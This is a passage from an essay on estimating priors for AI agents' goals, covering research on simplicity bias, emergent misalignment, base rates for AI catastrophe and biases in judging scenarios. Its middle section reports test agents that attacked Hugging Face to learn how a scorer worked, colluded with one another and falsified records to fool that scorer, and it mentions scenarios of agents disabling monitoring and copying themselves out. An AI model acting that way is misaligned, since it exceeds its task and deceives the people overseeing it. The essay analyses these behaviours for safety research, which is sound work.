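Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give one yes-or-no answer. There are 128 combinations of inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. They set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity by how far they could compress its list of 128 answers. The function that always answers yes is very simple by this measure, while a function whose answers follow no pattern is complex because its list hardly compresses at all.

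In random networks, any given simple function turned up far more often than any given complex one, with each additional bit of complexity roughly halving a function's probability. But each additional bit also doubles the number of functions. The two effects nearly cancel, so a random network is about as likely to compute a function of one level of complexity as of another.

Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 combinations and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the 64 training examples perfectly. A learner that chose among these at random would do no better than chance on the other 64, but the trained networks did much better when the target function was simple.

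To check that simplicity bias was responsible, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by drawing the initial weights from a wider range. The weakened networks still gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability, but they did significantly worse on simple targets because complex functions outnumber simple ones by an even larger factor. Similarly, even with an enormous bias towards good AI goals, training could still be more likely to produce a bad goal if bad goals outnumber good ones by enough.

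These probabilities describe networks with random weights, but developers train networks step by step. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) tested whether this difference matters. Each experiment typically involved training between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starts and counting how often each function appeared. Mingard and colleagues summarise the result as showing that, to a first approximation, training closely matches random sampling from the networks that fit the data. In their own experiments, they multiplied the prior for each level of complexity by the probability that functions of that complexity would fit the training data. The product predicted the main trends in what the trained networks learned.

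Simplicity bias favours the intended goal only if that goal is simple. In the strongly biased networks, the most common function was typically simpler than the target. An agent might likewise learn "make the tests pass" when its developers wanted "write code that does what the user needs", if the first goal is simpler and earns the same score. Mingard and colleagues also expect large language models to have important biases other than simplicity.

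### The volume of a trained network

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) extended this work to Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. They moved the trained model's weights in random directions and measured how far the weights could move before the model's predictions changed noticeably. From these distances, they estimated how much of the space of possible weights is occupied by nearby networks that behave almost identically to the trained one.

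They put the chance of hitting this region with random initial weights at about one in 10 to the power of 360 million. That is far smaller than the one in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ chance that a commenter on counting arguments made up for a friendly superintelligence, yet ordinary training produced the model. The important comparison is between the size of this region and the sizes of the regions for other networks that do equally well in training.

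Scherlis and Belrose made one such comparison. They trained one image classifier normally and another to do well on its training images but badly on a separate set. As they had predicted, the second network had a smaller region. This supports what they call the *volume hypothesis*, that training finds networks that generalise well mainly because those networks take up more of the space of weights. They think the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which training samples networks exactly in proportion to volume and fit, is probably false.

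If a schemer's region were much smaller than that of an equally successful agent with the intended goals, the company could assign scheming a lower probability. Scherlis and Belrose hope that their estimates might eventually help to detect scheming, but the method is far from accurate enough to set a prior. Its simplest version usually underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. The improved version does better, but they don't know how accurate it is. Many of the errors might cancel in a comparison of two similar networks, but nobody has shown this for agents with different goals.

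The company's agent also starts reinforcement learning as a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing, rather than with random weights. Its implicit prior therefore depends on what that model has already learned.

### Training on one kind of misconduct

Researchers can also train an agent in a way that leaves its goal ambiguous and see what it does. In an early example, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the end of a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. This showed that an agent can keep its skills in a new situation while pursuing an unintended goal. But the agent had no knowledge from outside its game, so the result is now mostly of historical interest for estimating the goals of agents built from language models.

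More recent experiments study *emergent misalignment*, in which further training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a language model behave badly in many unrelated situations. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they trained a model on insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated prompts such as "I am bored".

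The training data fit both a narrow lesson (write insecure code) and a broad one (be harmful), and the model learned something closer to the broad one. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (E. Turner, Soligo et al.) notes that experts surveyed before the result was published had found it highly unexpected, so their implicit prior evidently differed from the model's.

Training data can have a large effect on how often a model gives misaligned answers. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's share of misaligned answers rose from zero to about 41% after training on risky financial advice.

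One explanation is that the broad lesson, "give harmful advice", is easier to learn than the narrow one, "give harmful advice, but only about money". Zhang and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues compared the two on measures of efficiency and stability, and found the broad one much easier to reach. This would fit with the broad lesson's shorter description length. A model that has read about many kinds of people may already represent general harmfulness, in which case training only needs to strengthen that representation.

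Zhang and colleagues looked for a way to avoid the broad lesson. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice several times, varying how the size of the training steps changed over time, hoping to find a run that learned the advice at least as well as another but behaved better elsewhere. The differences they found shrank as they tested the runs on more questions. They concede that all the runs may have ended in the same region of weights, so a narrow solution could still exist outside that region.

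They also found signs that the model's earlier state shapes the result. Its internal activity on each question before the narrow training predicted 20% to 50% of the variation across questions in how harmful its answers later became. The rest must depend partly on the training data, since different narrow datasets led to different patterns of harm.

Another explanation is that further training wears away the model's earlier safety training, so older behaviour returns. In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from a public website. Both sets produced broad misalignment, although the downvoted answers produced more. The misalignment from upvoted answers fits this explanation rather well, because a model that learns from good answers presumably isn't learning to be harmful.

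The two explanations affect a prior differently. If training readily creates broad bad motives, the company should worry about every flaw in its scorer. If training mainly weakens the effects of earlier training, the company should worry about how much training comes after the safety training, even when the scorer is sound.

### How reliable the effect is

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined 12 open models and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It concludes from this that the effect doesn't emerge reliably below a certain size. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the strong effects in the 32-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, so the result probably depends on the training data and how researchers score the answers.

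The same study found that models mastered the narrow task before they became broadly misaligned. In most cases, stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept more than 90% of the performance on the task. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that misalignment usually grew as a model fitted its training data more closely. A developer who keeps training to gain the last few per cent of performance may therefore be more likely to get a broadly misaligned agent than one who stops earlier.

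Other researchers doubt that the effect reflects a stable change in motives. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a difference in response length accounted for much of the almost immediate recovery a misaligned model seemed to make after a few good examples. When the researchers removed that difference, the models again went through cycles of misalignment and recovery. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that misalignment scores shift substantially when different judges score identical answers, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. It describes the reason for such broad generalisation as still contested.

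These experiments support a modest change to the company's prior. With kludges on the list, the company gave reward-seeking a probability of 0.57 and a kludge 0.36 after the agent exploited the flawed scorer, or odds of about 1.6 to 1. Reward-seeking is a broad motive, while a kludge is a set of narrow lessons. If the experiments persuade the company that training produces broad motives twice as readily as it had assumed, the odds double to about 3.2 to 1. The factor of two is invented, and it is uncertain even whether the odds should rise, because most of these experiments trained models to imitate examples, whereas the company's agent learns from reward.

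### What OpenAI's agents wanted in July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face provides evidence from agents that learned from reward. In July 2026, about 700 of the agents OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks joined the attack. OpenAI then let outside researchers study the agents' messages and written reasoning. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research wrote the resulting report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

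Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they wanted the automated scorer to pass them anyway. They could already work out the required answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

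OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the agents had a slightly different motive, which was to find solutions to their tasks. The difference matters for choosing between hypotheses because looking for answers could be a narrow habit that was rewarded in training. An agent that already has the answer and still wants to fool the scorer seems to care more directly about the score. METR's account is more convincing on this point because it explains why agents that could already produce the answers carried on.

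Agents with the intended goals would be very unlikely to behave like this, so the evidence counts heavily against that hypothesis for these agents. It also counts against scheming, at least the careful kind. In the cases METR examined, agents that reasoned about falsifying their records aimed to deceive only the automated scorer, not humans. They often said so explicitly in their written reasoning, which human investigators later read. An agent with a hidden long-term goal would have good reason to worry about investigators reading it.

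The agents' willingness to help one another is harder to explain by reward-seeking. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, although an agent that cared only about its own score should have let others take the risk. Some of these sacrifices were small, however. Agents looking for volunteers often approached those that were near the end of their allotted work, and at least one tried to recruit an agent by telling it that it had no score left to lose.

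A kludge explains the cooperation more easily. OpenAI trains its agents to work together through an official tool and believes that they generalised from this to unofficial cooperation, which training then sometimes rewarded. Its review also found that cheating and attempts to evade restrictions became more common over the training runs that led to these agents. Training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour, as the behavioural selection model describes. But the rise in cheating and evasion doesn't favour a kludge over a reward-seeker, because training would have rewarded the same actions in either.

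OpenAI also found that running agents with the instructions and software it provides to customers could make break-ins more than 100 times rarer on a test it built after the incident. Motives that depend so strongly on context look more like a kludge than a single wish for reward. But a reward-seeker might also behave better if the new instructions led it to expect a penalty.

Suppose the company judges that the whole pattern of conduct is three times as likely from a kludge as from a reward-seeker, and that its own agent was trained in a very similar way. The odds of 3.2 to 1 for reward-seeking then drop to about even. If the agent's training was quite different, the July incident should change the odds much less.

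OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and METR analysed only the roughly 1,200 that found a way to communicate. According to OpenAI, 22% of the tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The incident therefore shows what such agents may want when they can't succeed honestly, but not how often they would have the same motives in ordinary work. METR also had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and it says those agents were often unreliable.

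### From present systems to later ones

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, drew a much stronger conclusion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). She writes that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with cheating from six months earlier. She thinks another change of the same size in cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could make agents try to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company. She expects leading agents will probably be able to do so within six months.

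A reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found communication and concealment useful. This fits most of what METR found, but it is only partly reassuring. An agent that wants only to pass a test may do little harm while fooling the scorer is its best method. If it later becomes able to take control of the computers that run the scorer, the same motive could lead it to do that. Cotra's argument therefore doesn't require the agents to become schemers. It does require their ambitions to keep growing, and one incident isn't enough to establish that trend.

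The emergent-misalignment results raise a similar problem. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and the severity of its misalignment, which suggests the effect may be worse in larger models. But size accounts for only about 45% of the variation in severity among the 12 models (the square of 0.67), and the models also differed in who made them and how.

Present systems are useful for comparing training methods. A developer can train two copies of a model with different scorers and see which one cheats more, or check whether past training runs rewarded misconduct, as OpenAI did. This can show that a particular training flaw produces a particular motive in present systems. Whether the flaw will produce the same motive in a later agent depends on how similar that agent is to the systems tested.

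Some likely differences would make tests less informative. An agent that understands its situation better can more easily recognise a test and behave well in it, whatever its goals. In the worked example, this would raise the share of unintended goals that pass every test.

Later agents may also acquire motives from one another. The July incident suggests how this could happen. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Training had made them willing to cooperate, but they adopted this particular aim during the test. A developer who had studied each agent separately might not have predicted this.

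The company can allow for all this by giving a probability to the assumption that later agents will resemble present ones in the relevant ways. Suppose its study of present agents lowers the probability of a schemer from 10% to 2%, and it thinks there is a 50% chance that the result will carry over. If it keeps its original 10% for the case where the result doesn't carry over, its estimate for a later agent is

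0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.06

Even if further work on present agents reduced the 2% to zero, the estimate would fall only to 5%. To lower it further, the company would need evidence about whether later agents will form their motives in the same way.

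## Taking base rates from past cases

Many forecasters begin with history instead of a theory of how agents form their motives. They look for a *reference class*, a set of past cases that resemble the new one, and use the frequency of the outcome in that set, called the *base rate*, as their prior. They then adjust it for how the new case differs.

### The reference class problem

Suppose the company has already trained 40 coding agents, and 4 of them exploited a flawed scorer. That gives a prior of 10% that the new agent will do so. But 8 of the 40 learned from the same kind of scorer as the new agent, and 3 of those exploited it, which gives 38%. Only 2 of the 40 were about as capable as the new agent, and 1 of them exploited its scorer, which gives 50%. Each figure is correct for its class. The smallest class contains the agents most similar to the new one, but it has only two members,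 so a single different result would have made the figure 0% or 100%.

Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. We can classify the same event in several ways, and its probability changes with the classification. People usually treat it as a difficulty for the view that probabilities are frequencies. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), Alan Hájek argues that the other main interpretations of probability, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief, have their own versions of it. So the company can't escape the problem by saying that its prior is only a degree of belief.

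More data doesn't remove the difficulty either. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone making a great many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. This limit applies to predictions about the arrival of the first superhuman AI, which is an individual case.

Choosing a class is therefore another kind of selection. A manager who wants to release the agent can accurately quote 10%, while a colleague who wants to delay it can accurately quote 50%. The cases within a class may also be a biased sample. For example, no class of past events can include human extinction, because no one would have survived to record it.

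### Freitas-Groff's estimates

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for the risk that superhuman AI will cause human extinction. He calls the work rough and advises readers to adjust his numbers. The table gives his averages for each class over fifty years.

| Reference class | What he measured | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
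| Newly intelligent species | Share of other species that they drove to extinction | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Known threats | Chance that asteroids, exploding stars, biological attacks and similar events kill everyone | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance of extinction, given that no earlier invention has caused it | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Present AI systems | Recorded deaths, extrapolated to eight billion | 0.07% | 0.14% |
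| Consumer products | Share of cars, drugs and meat with serious defects | 2.3% | 0.06% |

He gave the most weight to the class of species, less to the known threats, and much less to the others. He considers the AI figures almost worthless for estimating extinction risk, because he had so few deaths to extrapolate from and none of his fitted curves passed a statistical test.

His priors for extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The average across the classes is about 4% using arithmetic means and about 0.03% using geometric means, a difference of more than a factor of 100. The gap is this large because very small values lower a geometric mean much more than an arithmetic one.

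The choice of cases matters just as much. About half of all megafauna species (very large animals such as mammoths) died out soon after humans arrived. If the class contains only humans, the base rate is 50%. Freitas-Groff also considers the eight living species of great ape, of which only humans have caused extinctions as far as he knows, so he divides the 50% by eight and gets 6.25%. Dividing by the roughly 450 primate species instead gives 0.11%.

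Each division treats the future AI as a random draw from the class. People who worry about superhuman AI would object that it would resemble humans much more than gorillas, because humans are the species that gained a large lead in intelligence over the rest. People who worry less could answer that humans are only one case, and that picking the only ape that caused extinctions guarantees a high estimate. I don't think the fossil record can settle this, since both sides agree about past extinctions, such as that of the mammoths.

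The figures for inventions have a similar weakness. Since no invention has wiped out humanity, the simple frequency is zero. To avoid that result, Freitas-Groff uses the *Jeffreys prior*, which in effect adds half an extinction and half a non-extinction to the record. After *n* inventions without an extinction, the estimate is

1 / (2n + 2)

His published results imply that he counted either nine broad categories of threatening invention or 81 separate inventions. Counting nine gives a probability of 5%, while counting 81 gives 0.6%. As with the principle of indifference, the answer depends on how we divide things up.

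Freitas-Groff also had to decide how fast AI would act. Humans took thousands of years to kill off the megafauna, so an AI that worked at the same pace would cause almost no extinctions in its first fifty years. If he instead measures time by the number of computations performed, fifty years is enough for a loss as large as the one humans caused. He gives weight to both ways of measuring time.

The only class that produces an extinction risk well above 10% is the one based on what humans did to large animals, so anyone who wants to defend 50% from history has to rely on that comparison. The sudden arrival of humans seems to have made extinctions more severe. By Freitas-Groff's figures, 62% to 80% of megafauna disappeared in the Americas and Australia, where humans were new, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors for much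 longer.

He found much higher base rates for AI taking over resources that humans now control. These range from 5% to 60%, with means of about 16% to 26%, and come partly from the share of wealth and land that governments, companies and humans as a species have acquired. Anyone who uses his extinction figures of 0.03% or 4% as an estimate for all catastrophic outcomes will leave out those in which people survive without control over their future.

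Critics of this approach complain of "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps responding with a different reference class. Freitas-Groff accepts that there are many classes to choose from, but points out that the exchange at least shows which comparison each side depends on.

### Steinhardt's catastrophes

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt uses history to correct predictions based on stories. He thinks stories help explain a risk but are a poor way to predict it, because most are "far too specific to be probable" and follow a short chain of causes, whereas real catastrophes usually have several causes at once. In the leading account of the Black Death, for example, a change in climate drove infected rodents towards towns in Asia, and famine had already weakened people in Europe.

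He took lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour from Wikipedia and counted the events that killed at least 1% of the world's population in less than ten years. There have been 11 since 1500, or about 2% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the next fifty years is about 64%. For events that kill 10% of the population, he estimates 0.2% a year.

In these numbers, a catastrophe ten times as deadly is a tenth as frequent. Extending this pattern to the death of everyone would give a probability of 0.02% a year, or about 1% over fifty years. Steinhardt doesn't extend it that far, and it already fails for smaller catastrophes. It implies about 0.2 events a year that kill 0.1% of the population, but the record has only 0.08. The number of recorded catastrophes also appears to jump in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better farming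 should have made rarer. Steinhardt suspects that historians recorded more of the recent ones.

Steinhardt argues that base rates are useful even if the present is very different from the past, because they help us see which differences are important. People have invented many technologies, and none has caused a catastrophe on his list, so the fact that AI is a new technology shouldn't move us far from the base rate. We should ask instead whether AI shares features with the things that did cause catastrophes or extinctions, such as epidemics, invasive species and organised groups of people. He thinks it does, because it can copy itself, adapt quickly, coordinate and perhaps seek power.

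This is a better question than whether AI is new, but it still requires choosing a class. AI belongs to a class with no catastrophes if it is counted as a technology, but to one with many if it is counted as a self-copying newcomer. Steinhardt's study of extinctions suggests stricter criteria for the second class. Most predators don't wipe out their prey, because the prey adapt and because the predators starve when prey become scarce. Extinction usually requires a newcomer that the victims haven't adapted to and that doesn't depend on them. AI systems still depend on people for chips and electricity, so they meet the first condition better than the second. An AI that could maintain its own supplies would fit the class much more closely.

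### Davidson's prior for the arrival of general AI

Freitas-Groff states his result as a risk by 2070, but his fifty-year figures cover the first fifty years of superhuman AI. Someone who thinks such an AI has a 50% chance of arriving early enough should cut his 4% to about 2%. This requires a second prior, for when the AI will arrive.

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Tom Davidson derives a prior probability for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) from very little information. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He then imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much effort went into the field and that nobody has built AGI.

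A rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. But it also implies that researchers in 1956 should have assigned a 50% probability to AGI within one year and 91% within ten years. These probabilities are too high, because ambitious research projects almost never succeed so quickly.

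Davidson therefore changes the imaginary record. If the chance of success in the first year is *p* = 1/300, it is as though one success had already turned up in 300 trials. After *n* real failures there is one success in 300 + *n* trials, so the chance for the next year is

1 / (1/p + n)

By the end of 2026 there will have been 70 failures since 1956, which gives an estimate of 1/370, or 0.27%. This version assumes one "virtual success". With more, each failure would reduce the estimate by less. The table shows the effect of other values of *p* after the same 70 failures.

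| Chance of success in the first year | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 0.59% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 0.09% | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure reduce Laplace's estimate by a factor of 36, but reduce an initial estimate of 1/300 only to 1/370. Someone who expected the work to take centuries learns little from the first seventy years. So the result depends mainly on *p*.

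Davidson used four reference classes to choose *p*. He considers the most relevant to be ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years, but the list favours fields that succeeded, so he settled on a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to *p* = 1/300. Mathematical conjectures, which he considers the least relevant class, gave about 1/170. The other two classes provided upper limits. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak and favours a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

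He also tried measuring trials by researchers' work or computing power instead of years. Both have grown fast, so each coming year contains more trials, which raises the estimates. Overall, he put the probability of AGI by 2036 at about 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a sympathetic explanation of Davidson's report, says that the method depends very heavily on *p*, which comes from a subjective selection of reference classes. (It also mistakenly gives Davidson's preferred *p* as 4%, which is his estimate for AGI by 2036 when *p* is 1/300.) One reader of an online copy called the method useless because there is no clear-cut "first trial" that could have a sensible probability.

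Davidson answers this sort of objection by saying that the trials needn't be real. Setting *p* at 1/300 is equivalent to saying that in 1956 one should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 299 years. That claim makes sense without any trials, but it is plainly a guess, which supports Epoch's criticism.

Davidson's dates have become more outdated than his formula. He left out all evidence of how close AI systems were to AGI, and recommended that readers add it afterwards. In 2021 he thought this evidence should lower the estimates for the next few years, since AI systems were far from running a company or conducting scientific research. The steep rise in AI systems' time horizons since then makes that correction much harder to justify and may reverse it. His central case also assumed that developers would spend $1 billion on computing for an AI system in 2036, which now looks far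 too low.

The version that counts calendar years doesn't account for any of this. At the end of 2020, with *p* at 1/300, it gave AGI by 2036 a probability of 4.2%. At the end of 2026 it will give 2.6%, because six more years have passed without AGI. A forecaster who relied on it without adding newer evidence would have become more sceptical during six years of very fast progress.

### Whether "unprecedented" counts against a hypothesis

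Some people think that an unprecedented event should start with a very low probability, and that anyone who predicts one must supply strong evidence. On this view, the prior probability of AI takeover is near zero because nothing like it has happened.

Others reply that the future will be unprecedented whatever happens, so the lack of a precedent can't count against any one possibility in particular. If the world economy grew by 2% a year, it would be about 380 times its present size in 300 years, and growth could not continue like that for long without spreading beyond the Earth. A permanent end to growth or a global collapse would also be new.

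The sceptic can answer that one or two centuries of ordinary growth, the period people usually argue about, would not require anything so strange. Even if something unprecedented is bound to happen, that would not make AI takeover likely, because the probability is divided among all unprecedented futures, including many that nobody has thought of. The argument therefore removes a reason for a prior near zero but does not justify a high one.

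The sceptic is still right that, without a good base rate, it is hard to justify more than 90% confidence in any particular outcome. This applies equally to predictions of doom and of safety.

Davidson's third reference class suggests a more useful way to handle the objection that AGI would change the world too much to be realistic. He asks how often technology has changed work and society on that scale, assumes that it has happened twice, and concludes that *p* should be below 1/130 a year. At a constant 1/130, the chance of at least one such change in fifty years would be about 32%. This turns the objection into a number that people can dispute, although two cases are a very small class and he admits that there may be no true examples.

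### A procedure for using base rates

A person who wants a prior from past cases can limit the influence of their own preferences in four steps:

1. Define the outcome, the period and the unit. "Human extinction within fifty years of the first superhuman AI" is a different outcome from "loss of control by 2070", and a risk per system is different from a risk for all systems together.
2. Write down the rule for including cases before counting how they turned out. For inventions, the rule must say whether two kinds of nuclear weapon are one case or two.
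3. Use several classes, including one that a critic would choose.
4. Report the result for each class and the reason for any weights, as well as the average.

The company could apply this to its 40 earlier agents. Before looking at the results, it might decide to calculate separate rates for all 40, for the 8 with the same kind of scorer, and for the 2 of similar ability. It would then report that the prior for exploiting a flawed scorer is between 10% and 50%, and that the 50% figure comes from two agents. A manager could still prefer 10%, but would have to explain why the kind of scorer doesn't matter.

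The procedure requires knowing how each past case turned out. The company knows which of its agents exploited a scorer, but it may not know which had hidden long-term goals. If it had found no schemers among the 40, the formula for inventions would give 1/82, or about 1.2%. That assumes its checks would have caught every schemer. If they would have caught only half, the figure roughly doubles. If they would have caught none, the 40 agents provide no evidence about scheming.

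## Correcting for how scenarios come to attention

The company's 40 earlier agents can't give it a base rate for hidden goals that its checks would have missed. For hypotheses about such goals, people mostly rely on scenarios and arguments they have come across. These have already been selected, because somebody had to think of them, write them down and interest other people in them. If this selection favours some kinds of scenario regardless of how likely they are, people's priors will probably favour them too.

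### Scenarios that make good stories

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, suggests that people's sense of which futures are realistic may come partly from films, television and novels. If so, they will overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories, an error he calls *good-story bias*. Film-makers rarely show humanity dying out suddenly, with no warning and no successor, which would be dull to watch. Bostrom thinks this may be much more probable than human heroes driving off an army of robots.

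Some evidence for this kind of bias comes from research on causes of death. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people overestimated how often some causes kill and underestimated others that were just as common. The possible sources they identified included how often people hear about a cause and how memorable it is. But Bostrom considered the wider evidence on such biases ambiguous, and he warned against assuming that findings about personal risks apply to risks to humanity.

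Correcting for good-story bias doesn't necessarily make a person less worried, because it raises the probability of dull disasters as well as lowering that of dramatic ones. Suppose someone assigns a probability of 6% to a robot war and 2% to a quiet, gradual loss of control, for a total of 8%. If the bias has doubled the first figure and halved the second, the corrected total is 3% + 4% = 7%. If it has doubled the first but cut the second to a third of what it should be, the corrected total is 3% + 6% = 9%.

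The schemer would make a much better villain in a story than the other agents in the company's hypotheses. The kludge has no plan, which may be one reason it was missing from the company's first list.

### Privileging the hypothesis

A hypothesis can also get too much probability just because somebody mentioned it. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Privileging the Hypothesis*, imagined a murder in a town of a million people, with no fingerprints and, at first, no witnesses. Three detectives each suggest a personal enemy as a suspect. Only one of these suspects, Mortimer Snodgrass, has brown hair. A witness then reports seeing a brown-haired person leaving, and the police decide that Mortimer did it.

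If 400,000 people in the town have brown hair, the witness has raised Mortimer's probability from one in a million to one in 400,000. The police think it has gone from about a third to near certainty, because they have stopped thinking about the other 999,997 people.

Yudkowsky uses bits to show how much evidence the detectives skipped. If one of a billion boxes contains a diamond, narrowing the search to ten boxes takes about 27 bits of evidence. Another four bits are enough to make one of the ten more likely than not to hold the diamond. Most of the evidence is therefore needed before any particular box deserves special attention.

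How much this correction matters for AI depends on how specific the hypothesis is. "The agent has some hidden long-term goal" covers a huge range of possible agents, so it may need little evidence to be worth considering. "The agent will switch off its monitoring and copy itself to a rival company's computers" is one of a vast number of equally detailed stories, and reading about it in a newspaper is no evidence that it will happen.

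One reader of the essay objected that considering a hypothesis is not a logical error, since a perfect reasoner could think about Mortimer all day and still give him one chance in a million. This is correct, and it suggests writing down a probability for a scenario before discussing it at length.

The accusation of privileging a hypothesis is also easy to misuse, because people disagree about how many alternatives there are. In Yudkowsky's main real example, a dispute about quantum mechanics, he says there must be "a trillion better ways" to answer an open question than the theory he rejects. Defenders of that theory wouldn't accept his count. Similarly, anyone who says that people privilege the hypothesis of AI takeover has to show that the reasons for singling it out are no better than the detectives' reasons for naming their enemies.

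### Detail and judged probability

The way someone describes an outcome affects how likely it seems. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) proposes that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Listing the possibilities a description covers, called *unpacking*, generally makes the event seem more likely.

The effect also occurs in experts. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 physicians the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them divided 100% between two diagnoses and "none of the above". The others did the same with three more diagnoses added to the list. The average probability of gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

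Unpacking lists the parts of an event, but added detail can also narrow the event being described. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested the effect of this narrowing in 1982 by asking people about events that might happen the following year. One group judged how likely an outcome was, and another judged how likely the same outcome was together with a possible cause. The table compares brief and detailed descriptions from all three pieces of research.

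| Event | Judged probability, brief description | Judged probability, detailed description | What the detail adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from natural causes | 58% | 73% | Cancer and heart attack, judged separately from other natural causes |
| A diagnosis not on the short list | 50% | 69% | Three named diagnoses |
| A North American flood that drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | 3.1% | A Californian earthquake that causes it |
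| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | 0.47% | A Russian invasion of Poland |

In the first two rows, both descriptions cover the same possibilities, so the figures should match. In the last two, the detailed event can't be more probable than the brief one, yet people judged it more probable. Most of the people who answered the last question were professional analysts at a forecasting conference.

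Unpacking doesn't always bring an estimate closer to the truth. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 expert physicians about a man who had had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average estimates added up to 164%, and all were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature. When there were only two outcomes, survival or death in hospital, separate groups of medical students gave estimates that added up to 99%. People therefore seem to overestimate a specific possibility when its alternatives are left vague.

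Redelmeier and colleagues advise physicians to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. Readers are likely to assign a higher probability to an AI catastrophe if a report describes ten routes to one and sums up every other future as "things go well," and a lower probability if a company describes ten safeguards and sums up everything else as "residual risk."

Tversky and Kahneman also warned that scenarios make successful plans seem too likely. Each step of a plan can sound probable, but the many unlikely ways it could fail add up. Suppose a business forecasts that AI agents will do half its office work within two years. If this requires five things to go right, each with an independent probability of 80%, the forecast has a probability of only about 33%. The same arithmetic applies to a reassuring story in which developers notice a dangerous motive, find its cause, remove it and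 check that it has gone. It also applies to many stories of AI takeover, since the agent's plan has to succeed at several steps too.

### Who gets paid to make the argument

People hear an argument more often when someone is paid to make it, and the forecaster Nuño Sempere has argued that this is true of arguments for AI risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) employs people to communicate its view that AI is extremely dangerous, but, as Sempere pointed out, nobody has a job at a "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" explaining why MIRI is wrong. He thought the effect was strong, though he wasn't accusing anyone of trickery. He concluded that probabilities of 70% or 80% for an AI catastrophe within our lifetimes were probably incorrect.

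A MIRI employee replied that every widespread claim is subject to some selection. Twelve-syllable sentences are presumably a little rarer than eleven-syllable ones, but people can still judge whether they are true. When many people on both sides have argued about a question for decades, a reader can find the main counterarguments with a few more minutes of searching. The employee added that we would also expect a large number of arguments for AI risk if the arguments were correct, so the number alone doesn't show that there is a filter.

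The employee also denied that MIRI's incentives explained its views. Its founders originally wanted to build advanced AI as fast as possible, and it began to worry only after Yudkowsky examined his assumption that the result would be good. Its first big donor was attracted by its optimism and stopped giving money within a few years, when he decided that it was too gloomy about humanity's prospects. As for everyone else, the employee thought that:

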